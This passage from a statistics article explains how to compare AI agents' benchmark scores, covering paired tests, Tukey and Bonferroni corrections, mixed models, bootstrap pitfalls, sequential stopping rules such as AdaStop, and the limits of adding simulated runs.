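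Across all 325 pairs, 23% did not differ significantly. The analysis describes these pairs as "statistically equivalent", but it did not test for equivalence. It also controlled the false discovery rate at 5%, which is lenient when most pairs differ. With 77% of pairs declared different, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure treats p-values up to just under 0.04 as significant, which corresponds to a minimum gap of about 2.1 standard errors. Tukey's cutoff for 26 agents is about 3.7 standard errors, so a Tukey letter display of the same data would have left more than 23% of pairs sharing a letter.

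### Comparing agents task by task

When two agents have tried the same tasks, the evaluator can use a **paired** comparison, which works with the difference between their scores on each task. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give the variance of a difference between two agents' overall scores as

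Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2ρ √(Var(A) × Var(B))

where ρ is the correlation between the scores. If the two variances are similar and ρ is 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference is about 70% of its value for independent scores.

In another invented example, two agents each have one score per task on the same 100 tasks, and their scores have a standard deviation of 40 and a correlation of 0.8. An unpaired test uses a standard error of 40 × √(2/100), or about 5.7 points. The paired standard error is 40 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)/100), or about 2.5 points. In a 5% test of this one pair, pairing reduces the gap needed for significance from about 11 points to about 5. Without pairing, the evaluator would need 500 tasks to get the same precision. The evaluator doesn't need to estimate the correlation separately, because the standard deviation of the 100 differences already reflects it.

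The same problem affects charts that draw an interval around each agent's score. Longjohn and colleagues warn that two agents can differ significantly even if their 95% intervals overlap, so they draw 83.4% intervals, for which checking for overlap roughly matches a 5% test. But this conversion assumes independent scores. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the 83.4% intervals would still overlap until the agents were about 11 points apart, so readers would miss many differences that a paired test could find. Longjohn and colleagues also report Bonferroni-corrected intervals for the pairwise differences, which they consider more appropriate.

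When scores are pass or fail, a paired comparison uses only the tasks that one agent passes and the other fails, because the rest don't show which agent is better. If the agents are equally good, each of these tasks is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The exact form of **McNemar's test** works this way, and Asthana and colleagues used it to calculate the p-values in their comparison of research agents. In that comparison, o3 alone succeeded on one task and Gemini alone on six. The chance that seven coin tosses split at least that unevenly is 2 × (1 + 7)/2⁷, or 0.125.

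Pairing reduces the standard error only if the agents tend to succeed on the same tasks. In that study, Claude and Gemini never both succeeded on the same task, so their results were negatively correlated, at about −0.17. The paired standard error of their difference is 8.4 percentage points, slightly more than the unpaired 7.8. The paired value is still the right one, because the unpaired test produces too many false positives when the correlation is negative.

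### Keeping control over all pairs

Pairing doesn't remove the need to correct for multiple comparisons, but Tukey's test has a version for shared tasks. The evaluator first averages each agent's tries at each task, which gives a table with one row per task and one column per agent. The rows are called **blocks**. The next step is to remove the row and column averages from every entry:

e = score − agent's mean − task's mean + overall mean

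The variance of what remains is

s² = Σe² / ((k − 1)(m − 1))

for k agents and m tasks. Two agents differ significantly if their means are at least q × s/√m apart, where q is Tukey's cutoff for k agents and (k − 1)(m − 1) degrees of freedom. Suppose five agents face the same 100 tasks, again with a standard deviation of 40 and a correlation of 0.8 for every pair. The threshold is then about 6.9 points, compared with 15.5 if the evaluator ignores the shared tasks.

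This rule uses a single s, so it assumes that score differences vary equally for every pair of agents. That may be wrong when some agents are closely related. On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, for example, four entries run Claude Opus 4.5 with different supporting software. Suppose two of three agents share a model and their scores have a correlation of 0.9, while the third has a correlation of 0.5 with each of them (invented numbers). With 100 tasks and the same standard deviation for each agent, the standard error should be 1.8 points for the related pair and 4.0 for the other two pairs, but the block analysis uses 3.4 for all three. It would miss real differences between the related agents and separate them from the third agent too often.

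The evaluator can instead calculate a separate standard error for each pair from that pair's own differences. Using Tukey's cutoff with these relies on the unproved conjecture about correlated means, and on having enough tasks to estimate each standard error well. Paired t tests with a Bonferroni correction avoid the conjecture, because the correction works whatever the correlations are. They raise the cutoff only slightly, from about 2.74 standard errors to 2.87 for five agents and 100 tasks.

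### Mixed models

A table of blocks works best when every agent has tried every task equally often. If some tries are missing, a **mixed model** can use all the remaining scores. It treats the agents as fixed, meaning they are the ones the evaluator wants to compare, and the tasks as a random sample from a larger population. In the notation of common statistics packages, a suitable model is

score ~ agent + (1 | task) + (1 | task:agent)

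The second term gives each task its own effect on all agents. The third lets each agent be unusually good or bad at particular tasks. Tukey's test then compares the agents' means using the standard errors from the model. When no data are missing, this normally gives the same results as averaging the tries and using blocks.

Geburek, Mallik and colleagues (2024), in *LMEMs for post-hoc analysis of HPO Benchmarking*, apply this approach to algorithms that tune the settings of machine-learning systems. They reanalyse experiments from an earlier paper, in which each algorithm ran on more than 30 benchmarks with 50 seeds, and focus on three algorithms: random search, HyperBand and PriorBand. One of their models is loss ~ algorithm + (1 | benchmark). They use the model to estimate a mean for each algorithm, then compare the means with pairwise Tukey tests. To decide whether to include a term, they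 test whether it significantly improves the model's fit.

That formula has no term for algorithms that do unusually well on particular benchmarks, although the study finds such effects. PriorBand uses an expert's guess about good settings, and its performance relative to HyperBand changed with the quality of the guess. Without the extra term, the model treats the 50 seeds on one benchmark as 50 separate pieces of evidence about which algorithm is better in general, which is the mistake in the third row of the earlier table on a larger scale. If these effects made up only 10% of the variance left after removing the benchmarks' overall effects, the standard errors would be too small by a factor of about 2.4.

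Geburek and colleagues advise inexperienced users to keep to basic formulas and, when in doubt, to start with a simple analysis of variance. They warn that a complex model fitted to limited data can produce false differences. This is reasonable, but leaving out the task-by-agent term can produce them too. When the data have several tries per task, an evaluator who finds the full model too difficult can average each agent's tries on each task, then analyze the averages with tasks as blocks.

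### Matched seeds

In a simulation, the evaluator can also match random events across agents by giving each agent the same **seed**, the number that starts the random-number generator. Two agents with the same seed might face the same map or the same sequence of failures. Each seed then serves as a task and has its own row in the table of blocks.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, ran their main experiment on groups of 16 language-model agents, each with a job to complete before a deadline using two simulated servers. One server recovered from a failure while the status report still listed it as unavailable. The experiment had 24 conditions, which differed in the model, the instructions and the information shown. Each condition used the same 12 environment seeds, for a total of 288 episodes.

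In one comparison, Ezaki and colleagues tested whether it helped to tell the agents how the server might recover. For each seed, they averaged the share of missed deadlines over two layouts of the status report, then subtracted the average for groups given only a reminder of the rules from the average for groups given the description.

| Model | Change in missed deadlines, in points | 97.5% interval | Seeds favouring the description |
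|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | −29.2 | −32.0 to −26.6 | 12 of 12 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −36.5 | −40.9 to −32.8 | 12 of 12 |

By Bonferroni's argument, two 97.5% intervals both contain their true values at least 95% of the time. Each model's result also passes a much cruder test, which uses only the direction of the difference for each seed. All 12 seeds differed in the same direction, and the chance of that would be 2/2¹², or about 1 in 2,000, if the description made no difference.

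Each difference in this analysis is calculated from groups rather than single agents. The twelve groups of 16 contain 192 agents, but agents in the same group compete for the same servers and read the same reports. In a control experiment without a failure, GPT-6 Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents chose the first server, the ten that it rejected switched to the second, and the eight still waiting went back to the first. Counting 16 independent decisions in each round would have greatly exaggerated the evidence.

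Matching seeds helps only as far as the seeds affect the scores. An environment seed doesn't control the randomness in a language model's replies, and two agents that act differently may soon face different events even under the same seed. In the data that Geburek and colleagues analysed, the seed had no significant effect on any algorithm's performance, so matching by seed would have helped little.

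### Training runs and episodes

Trained agents' scores vary both because a training method produces a different agent each time it is run and because each agent scores differently from episode to episode. In a comparison of training methods, each training run is one independent observation. A thousand episodes from one trained agent measure that agent precisely but give little information about what the method would produce in another run.

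Suppose the evaluator trains five agents with each method and tests each agent on 100 episodes. The trained agents' true means have a standard deviation of 10 points, and one agent's episodes have a standard deviation of 20 (all invented). The standard error of the method's mean is

√(10²/5 + 20²/500) ≈ 4.6 points

Nearly all of it comes from the first term. Treating the 500 episodes as independent gives about 1.0 point instead. An ordinary 5% test of two equally good methods would then find a significant difference about two-thirds of the time.

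| Training runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | True standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 2.4 |

Running a hundred times as many episodes makes almost no difference, while spreading the original 500 episodes over more training runs helps a great deal. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* accordingly uses the number of seeds as the sample size when it compares the power and false positive rates of different tests.

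The software library rlberry builds this rule into its comparison tool. In rlberry's *Comparison of Agents*, three reinforcement-learning algorithms each train eight agents to balance a pole in the CartPole task. The tool averages each trained agent's episode scores into one number, so Tukey's test receives 24 observations.

| Pair | Mean scores | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C – PPO | 417 and 500 | 83 | 0.27 |
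| A2C – DQN | 417 and 260 | 157 | 0.017 |
| PPO – DQN | 500 and 260 | 240 | 0.0004 |

The tool's documentation gives 50 episodes per trained agent as the default, but rlberry's source code runs 100 unless the user supplies another evaluation function. The mismatch hardly matters, because each training run still contributes one number. If the tool passed every episode to the test, the number of observations would depend on this setting.

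Even when the observations are chosen correctly, the test's other assumptions can fail. PPO's average is exactly 500, so all eight of its agents must have scored the maximum in every episode, and their spread is zero. The tool's output implies standard deviations of about 158 points for A2C and 86 for DQN. By default, the SciPy function that the tool calls assumes equal variances, so PPO's zero lowers the pooled variance used in every comparison. With the Games-Howell test, the threshold for A2C and DQN would be about 172 points, and their 157-point gap would no longer be significant. The tool also offers a permutation test, which rlberry calls the safe choice when rewards are likely to be heavy-tailed or to have several peaks.

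In rlberry's *Compare Bandit Algorithms*, four algorithms choose among four options. Three options give a reward 60% of the time, and the fourth does so 90% of the time. Each algorithm makes 2,000 choices per training run, and each run is scored by how far its total reward falls short of what the best option would yield on average. With 50 training runs, each algorithm's 100,000 rewards become 50 observations, an even greater reduction. The choices within a run can't count as separate observations because each depends on what the algorithm learned from the earlier ones.

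Episodes or tasks are the right observations when the question is about particular trained agents, such as which of two finished models to deploy. Longjohn and colleagues take this view of large pretrained models, and compute their intervals by resampling the test questions. These intervals leave out the variation between training runs, which they accept because they evaluate only finished models and because training such a model even once can take many weeks. Their conclusions therefore apply to those models, not to the methods that produced them.

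### Bootstrap resamples are not runs

A benchmark often gives each agent only one overall score, so Tukey's test has no variation within each agent from which to estimate error. An evaluator can use the bootstrap to generate more scores by drawing a new set of tasks from the original ones, with replacement, recalculating the score, and repeating this 1,000 times. Statistics software will accept each agent's 1,000 scores as if they were separate runs, even though they all come from the same original results.

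Bootstrap resamples contain no new information, since they all reuse the same original data. The standard deviation of the resampled scores already estimates the standard error of the agent's mean. Tukey's test treats this standard deviation as the spread of single runs and divides it by the square root of the number of resamples. An evaluator can therefore make the threshold as small as they like by drawing more resamples.

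The table shows what happens to the five agents in the running example if the evaluator resamples each agent's runs and passes the resampled means to the test.

| Data passed to the test | Threshold, in points |
|---|---|
| Original runs | 7.15 (13.4 for pairs with C) |
| 100 resamples per agent | 0.9 |
| 1,000 resamples per agent | 0.3 |
| 10,000 resamples per agent | 0.09 |

With 1,000 resamples, the test separates all ten pairs, including C and D, which are 2 points apart and have a true standard error of almost 5. It would also find a significant difference between two equally good agents with 30 runs each about nine times out of ten. They would then share no letters, and the display would look unusually clear.

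The correct method is to estimate the uncertainty directly from the resamples. For a pair of agents, the evaluator calculates the difference between them in each resample, using the same resampled tasks for both, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the differences. More resamples make the ends of this range steadier but don't make it systematically narrower. Ezaki and colleagues used the bootstrap this way, resampling their 12 matched differences to form the intervals.

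To cover all pairs at once, the evaluator can calculate how many standard errors each resampled difference is from the observed one and keep the largest value from each resample. The 95th percentile of these largest values then replaces Tukey's cutoff. This method follows the same logic as the studentized range and accounts for the correlations between agents, but it is only approximate when there are few tasks. The permutation test in rlberry is similar, but it shuffles scores between agents without matching them by task or seed.

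OpenADMET, a project that builds models for drug discovery, ran a challenge to predict nine properties of molecules, such as how well they dissolve. Its rules call for bootstrap estimates of the error in each entry's score, followed by statistical tests of whether entries are distinct. This is consistent as long as the tests don't count the bootstrap resamples as observations. Swain, who works at OpenADMET, writes in *Peak Performance or Just Noise?* that the margins between top entries in such challenges are often smaller than the noise in the data. Swain warns that standard bootstrap methods make it easy to "p-hack" a benchmark by accident, producing significant results that reflect the analysis instead of the models, and examines paired bootstrap intervals and permutation tests as alternatives.

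## Do more simulated runs settle which agents differ?

Extra simulated runs add information, unlike bootstrap resamples. With enough runs, the Tukey-Kramer test will find a significant difference between almost any two agents, so a significant result depends partly on how much computing power the evaluator had available. An evaluator with a fast simulator can run every agent 3,000 times, far more often than an agronomist could repeat a field trial.

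The table shows the running example if all five agents had the same number of runs and their averages stayed the same.

| Runs per agent | Threshold, in points | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.1 | a | ab | b | b | c |
| 300 | 2.2 | a | b | c | c | d |
| 3,000 | 0.7 | a | b | c | d | e |

With 3,000 runs each, even two agents 1 point apart get separate letters. The simultaneous interval for their difference runs from about 0.3 to 1.7 points. One agent is ahead, but by much less than the 5 points that mattered to the buyer in the earlier example.

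With enough runs, the test can detect any true gap, however small. Detecting a gap of 0.1 points with 80% probability would take about 255,000 runs per agent. Two different programs nearly always have slightly different true mean scores, so enough runs will nearly always separate them, unless both score the maximum every time.

### The case against testing simulation output

Some modellers conclude that significance tests should not be used on simulation results. White, Rassweiler and colleagues (2014) give two reasons in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*. Researchers can make a p-value as small as they like by running the model more times. They also know in advance that the null hypothesis is false, because they programmed the model differently in each condition.

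Their main example is a study of TRITON, a model of lobsters, sea urchins and seaweed on rocky reefs. The modellers simulated the reef 8,000 times with each of three formulas for how lobsters' feeding responds to the supply of prey. The difference between the formulas was highly significant (F = 67.5, p < 10⁻¹⁵). The modellers conceded that this significance was due to the 24,000 runs, compared the results by eye and decided that the formula had little effect. With that many runs, the F value corresponds to only about 0.6% of the variance, which supports their conclusion.

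White and colleagues would have preferred the modellers to decide what size of effect would matter, then measure the effect's size. They accept using analysis of variance to measure how much each factor contributes, provided the modellers don't report the p-values.

Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026), in *When is Enough Enough?*, renew the argument and propose a stopping rule that doesn't use p-values. After each run, the researcher divides the variance of the results so far by their mean and multiplies by 100. The researcher stops running the simulation once this figure has changed by less than a preset amount, Ω, for a preset number of runs in a row.

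The researcher can use the rule to judge when the estimate of the spread has settled down, but not whether there are enough runs to compare two agents. The rule would require about the same number of runs whether the agents were 1 point apart or 20. It also depends on the units. Recording scores from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100 makes the figure 100 times smaller, so the simulation would end much sooner with the same Ω.

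### When runs are few

Some simulations are too slow to repeat until a difference becomes significant. These are common among learning agents, where one run may take days or weeks of training, although Lofgren and colleagues consider them "very rare". *AdaStop* surveyed the deep reinforcement learning papers at a major machine-learning conference in 2022. Of the 18 that used MuJoCo, a popular set of simulated robots, 11 had three to five runs and only 3 had more than ten.

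With so few runs, chance could still plausibly explain a gap. If the five agents in the example had 5 runs each, the threshold would be about 19 points, and only A and E would differ significantly.

The other objection, that the null hypothesis is false anyway, is also weaker for agents. Tukey argued that the real question is which agent is better, and Benjamini and Braun quote his three possible answers: "up", "down" and "uncertain". The evaluator still needs a test to tell "uncertain" from the other two.

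Sometimes "no difference" is a realistic hypothesis. *Model-independent comparison of simulation output* (2015) discusses checks on whether two implementations of the same model produce the same results. An evaluator who has rewritten an agent's code without meaning to change its behaviour faces a similar question. A significant difference would reveal a mistake, but a non-significant one wouldn't prove that the behaviour was unchanged.

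### Judging size as well as significance

The objection to large run counts is sound as far as it concerns letters and p-values reported alone. An interval avoids the problem because the evaluator can compare it with zero and also with the equivalence margin. With a margin of 5 points, there are four possible outcomes:

| Interval for the difference | Excludes zero? | Entirely within 5 points of zero? | Conclusion |
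|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 to 19.2 (A–D, 30 runs each) | yes | no | A is better, and the lead may be large enough to matter |
| 0.3 to 1.7 (3,000 runs each) | yes | yes | One agent is better, but not by enough to matter |
| −0.4 to 1.0 (3,000 runs each) | no | yes | Either agent could be better, but the difference is too small to matter |
| −1.2 to 13.2 (A–B, 30 runs each) | no | no | The runs don't settle either question |

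A letter display gives separate letters in the first two rows and a shared letter in the last two. It therefore doesn't distinguish a trivial lead from a potentially large one, or agents shown to be nearly tied from agents whose difference is still unresolved.

In the first row, the lead may or may not exceed the margin. For A and E, the interval runs from 14.8 to 29.2, so A's lead certainly matters if the interval is correct. According to Benjamini and Braun, Tukey was more interested in the smallest difference an interval allows than in the largest. That focus suits evaluations with few runs, where it is unclear whether a lead is big enough to matter. With thousands of runs, the largest difference is often more useful, because it can show that a statistically significant lead is too small to matter.

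People who deploy language models face the same choice. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, point out that a gain of 0.1 points may not justify replacing a model even if it is statistically significant. In one of their experiments, a new model replaces the old one only if it is at least 2 points better, with 95% confidence.

### Adding runs until the letters separate

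Suppose agents A and B share a letter after 30 runs each. The evaluator adds 30 more runs, tests again, and repeats this until they no longer share one. Even if each test has a 5% error rate, the whole procedure has a higher one, because every added test gives two equal agents another chance to differ significantly.

*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the chance of at least one false positive when researchers test two equal treatments at the 5% level at regular intervals:

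| Number of tests | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false positive | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 37% | 53% |

With no limit on the number of tests, the chance of eventually declaring two equal agents different is 100%. As runs accumulate, the average difference between the agents shrinks towards zero, but so does its standard error. The ratio of the two keeps fluctuating and eventually crosses any fixed cutoff. These figures are for a single pair, but the familywise error rate of a Tukey-Kramer display also starts at 5% and rises with each new test.

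Testing repeatedly as runs accumulate raises the chance of a false positive. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated 200 tosses of a fair coin and tested for bias after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. At least one of the five tests was significant in 16.5% of simulations.

An evaluator who plans the tests in advance can make each one stricter. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports McPherson's calculation that ten tests at the 1.07% level have an overall error rate of 5%. For one pair with many runs, testing at the 1.07% level instead of 5% raises the cutoff from 1.96 standard errors to about 2.55.

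Arviv and colleagues use this kind of correction to compare 1,000 pairs of vision-language models from the top 50 on a public leaderboard. They test after every 100 examples and stop when a difference is significant. Pairs more than 2 points apart usually needed at most 40% of the benchmark, while those less than 1.2 points apart typically needed all of it. Stopping early when two models were within 2 points saved many examples for the closest pairs. The study corrects for repeated tests but deliberately not for comparing many pairs, so its results couldn't be used directly in a letter display.

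An **anytime-valid** test allows any number of looks without planning them in advance. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each new result at odds that would be fair if the null hypothesis were true. If it is true, the gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check the gambler's money after every run and reject the null hypothesis if it reaches $20. In the coin-tossing simulation, a test of this type gave false positives 3.1% of the time.

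*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a harder case with 241 tests, one after every 10 respondents from 100 to 2,500. The anytime-valid method still kept the false positive rate below 5%.

With many agents, these methods save the most when the evaluator stops running each agent as soon as the question about that agent is answered. In Khosravi and Huo's simulated search for the top three models, stopping each model separately took 22% of the full evaluation, compared with 84% when all the models had to stop together.

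### How AdaStop works

AdaStop, a test for comparing reinforcement-learning agents, corrects for both repeated looks and multiple pairs. It also doesn't require scores to follow a bell curve. The evaluator first chooses the number of runs in a batch, N, the maximum number of batches, K, and the familywise error rate, usually 5%. The test then proceeds as follows:

1. Run every agent N times. For each pair, add up each agent's scores so far and take the difference between the totals.
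2. Shuffle the scores between the agents many times, keeping each batch separate, and recalculate the differences. If the agents' scores have the same distribution, the shuffled differences show what chance alone could produce.
3. Record the largest difference among all undecided pairs in each shuffle. These values determine the threshold, just as the widest gap does in Tukey's test. Each batch may use up only 1/K of the 5% error rate.
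4. If the largest real difference exceeds the threshold, declare that pair different and remove it. Recalculate the threshold for the remaining pairs and repeat until no pair exceeds it.
5. Run another batch for agents with undecided pairs. Stop when every pair has been decided or after K batches.

AdaStop's early looks are strict. With two agents and five runs each, there are 126 ways to divide the ten scores into two sets of five. If K is 6, the first look is allowed an error rate of 0.05/6, or about 0.8%, which is just over one division in 126. AdaStop can therefore declare a difference after the first batch only if every run of one agent scores higher than every run of the other.

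*AdaStop* proves that the test has strong control of the familywise error rate for any number of runs, where an error means separating agents whose score distributions are identical. For agents with equal means but differently shaped distributions, the guarantee holds only in the limit of large batches. In simulations with at most 25 runs per agent, the test separated such agents up to about 10% of the time in one case and up to 20% in another, where one agent did slightly worse than the other in most runs and much better in a few. The paper recommends choosing N and K so that N × K is at least 30.

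Errors were rarer in a comparison of ten simulated agents, repeated 5,000 times. AdaStop falsely separated at least one pair with equal means in 4.7% of the repetitions, and at least one pair with identical distributions in 1.8%.

*AdaStop* measured power using recorded scores from two algorithms, SAC and TD3, that had learned to control a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. With at most five batches of four runs per agent, its test detected the difference 82% of the time, using about 12 runs per agent on average. Standard tests with a fixed run count need 15 runs per agent for 80% power. The reduction is modest, and an evaluator has to be ready to do up to 20 runs per agent.

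A larger experiment compared SAC with three other algorithms (PPO, TRPO and DDPG) on five MuJoCo robots, using 5 to 30 runs each. On HalfCheetah, 5 runs were enough to separate SAC from all the others. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, AdaStop separated SAC from TRPO and DDPG after 10 runs but had not separated it from PPO after 30. The paper concludes that SAC and PPO "perform equally" there, but the lack of a significant difference after 30 runs doesn't show that they are equal.

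With an optional rule, AdaStop ends the comparison of a pair early if their difference is unusually small compared with the differences obtained by shuffling. On another robot, Walker2d, the rule reduced the maximum from 30 runs to 10 without changing any decision. The paper leaves a fuller theoretical analysis of the rule for later work.

### Choosing the number of runs in advance

The simplest way to avoid repeated looks is to fix the number of runs before starting and test once. The earlier power formula gives about 102 runs per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap among five agents.

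An evaluator who also wants to recognize unimportant differences should plan for the width of the intervals instead. If each simultaneous interval extends no more than w points on either side of the observed gap, the number of runs per agent must be at least

n = 2(c × s / w)²

where c is the Tukey cutoff in standard errors of a difference and s is the standard deviation. A good choice for w is half the margin, here 2.5 points. If the observed gap is less than 2.5 points, the interval then lies within 5 points of zero, and if the gap is more than 2.5 points, the interval excludes zero. No pair can end up in the last row of the earlier table, where the runs settle neither question. For the example this takes about 240 runs per agent, or 1,200 in total.

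The calculation needs an estimate of the standard deviation, which a few pilot runs can provide. If the true standard deviation is 12 instead of 10, the evaluator will need about 345 runs per agent. Someone who has already looked at the results and wants more runs can treat the existing runs as a pilot, choose a new run count and test only the new runs.

Arviv and colleagues argue against fixed sample sizes. In their experiment, a fixed sample of 1,200 examples distinguished 55% of model pairs, while their sequential method distinguished 76%. But the sequential method could use up to the full benchmark of about 14,400 examples, so the comparison mainly shows that 1,200 was too few. They note that a fixed-size analysis is more powerful for the same number of examples. Sequential testing is worthwhile when runs take a lot of compute and some agents may differ by a lot. If runs take very little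 compute, a fixed number is easier to plan and reproduce.

### What more runs can't repair

More runs make an evaluator more certain of how agents perform under the conditions tested, but by themselves they provide no evidence about other tasks, environments or prompts. In the MuJoCo experiment, PPO scored about as well as SAC on some robots but was the worst of the four algorithms on HalfCheetah. Running PPO 30,000 times on HalfCheetah alone would not have shown how well it does on the other robots.

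Suppose one agent leads another by an average of 2 points across all the environments that matter, but its lead varies between environments with a standard deviation of 6 points (invented numbers). If an evaluator picks one environment at random and runs each of the five agents in the report 3,000 times there, the worse of the two overall will come out significantly better about a third of the time. That result is correct for the chosen environment, but it doesn't show which agent is better across all of them.

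Spreading a fixed number of runs over more environments helps much more than adding runs to one. With 100 runs in each of 30 environments, the standard error of the overall difference would be about 1.1 points, compared with 6.0 for 3,000 runs in a single environment. This calculation assumes the 30 environments are a random sample of those that matter.

Benchmarks seldom provide such a sample. Researchers who use Atari video games, for example, often run each agent about three times per game and count the games it wins. *AdaStop* points out that score distributions differ between games, so a count of wins carries no proper statistical guarantee. It describes the right way to combine results across games as an open problem, and its test applies to one task at a time.

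Prompts can matter as much as environments. In the server experiment from the previous section, adding one description to the prompt sharply reduced missed deadlines. A comparison of two language-model agents could therefore give a different result under a different prompt, however many runs it included.

More runs also can't separate causes that always occur together. Each of the four algorithms in the MuJoCo experiment came from a different software library, with settings that the library's developers had chosen. SAC's lead on HalfCheetah could come from the algorithm, the library's code or the settings. To find out which, an evaluator would have to run several algorithms from the same library, or the same algorithm from several libraries.
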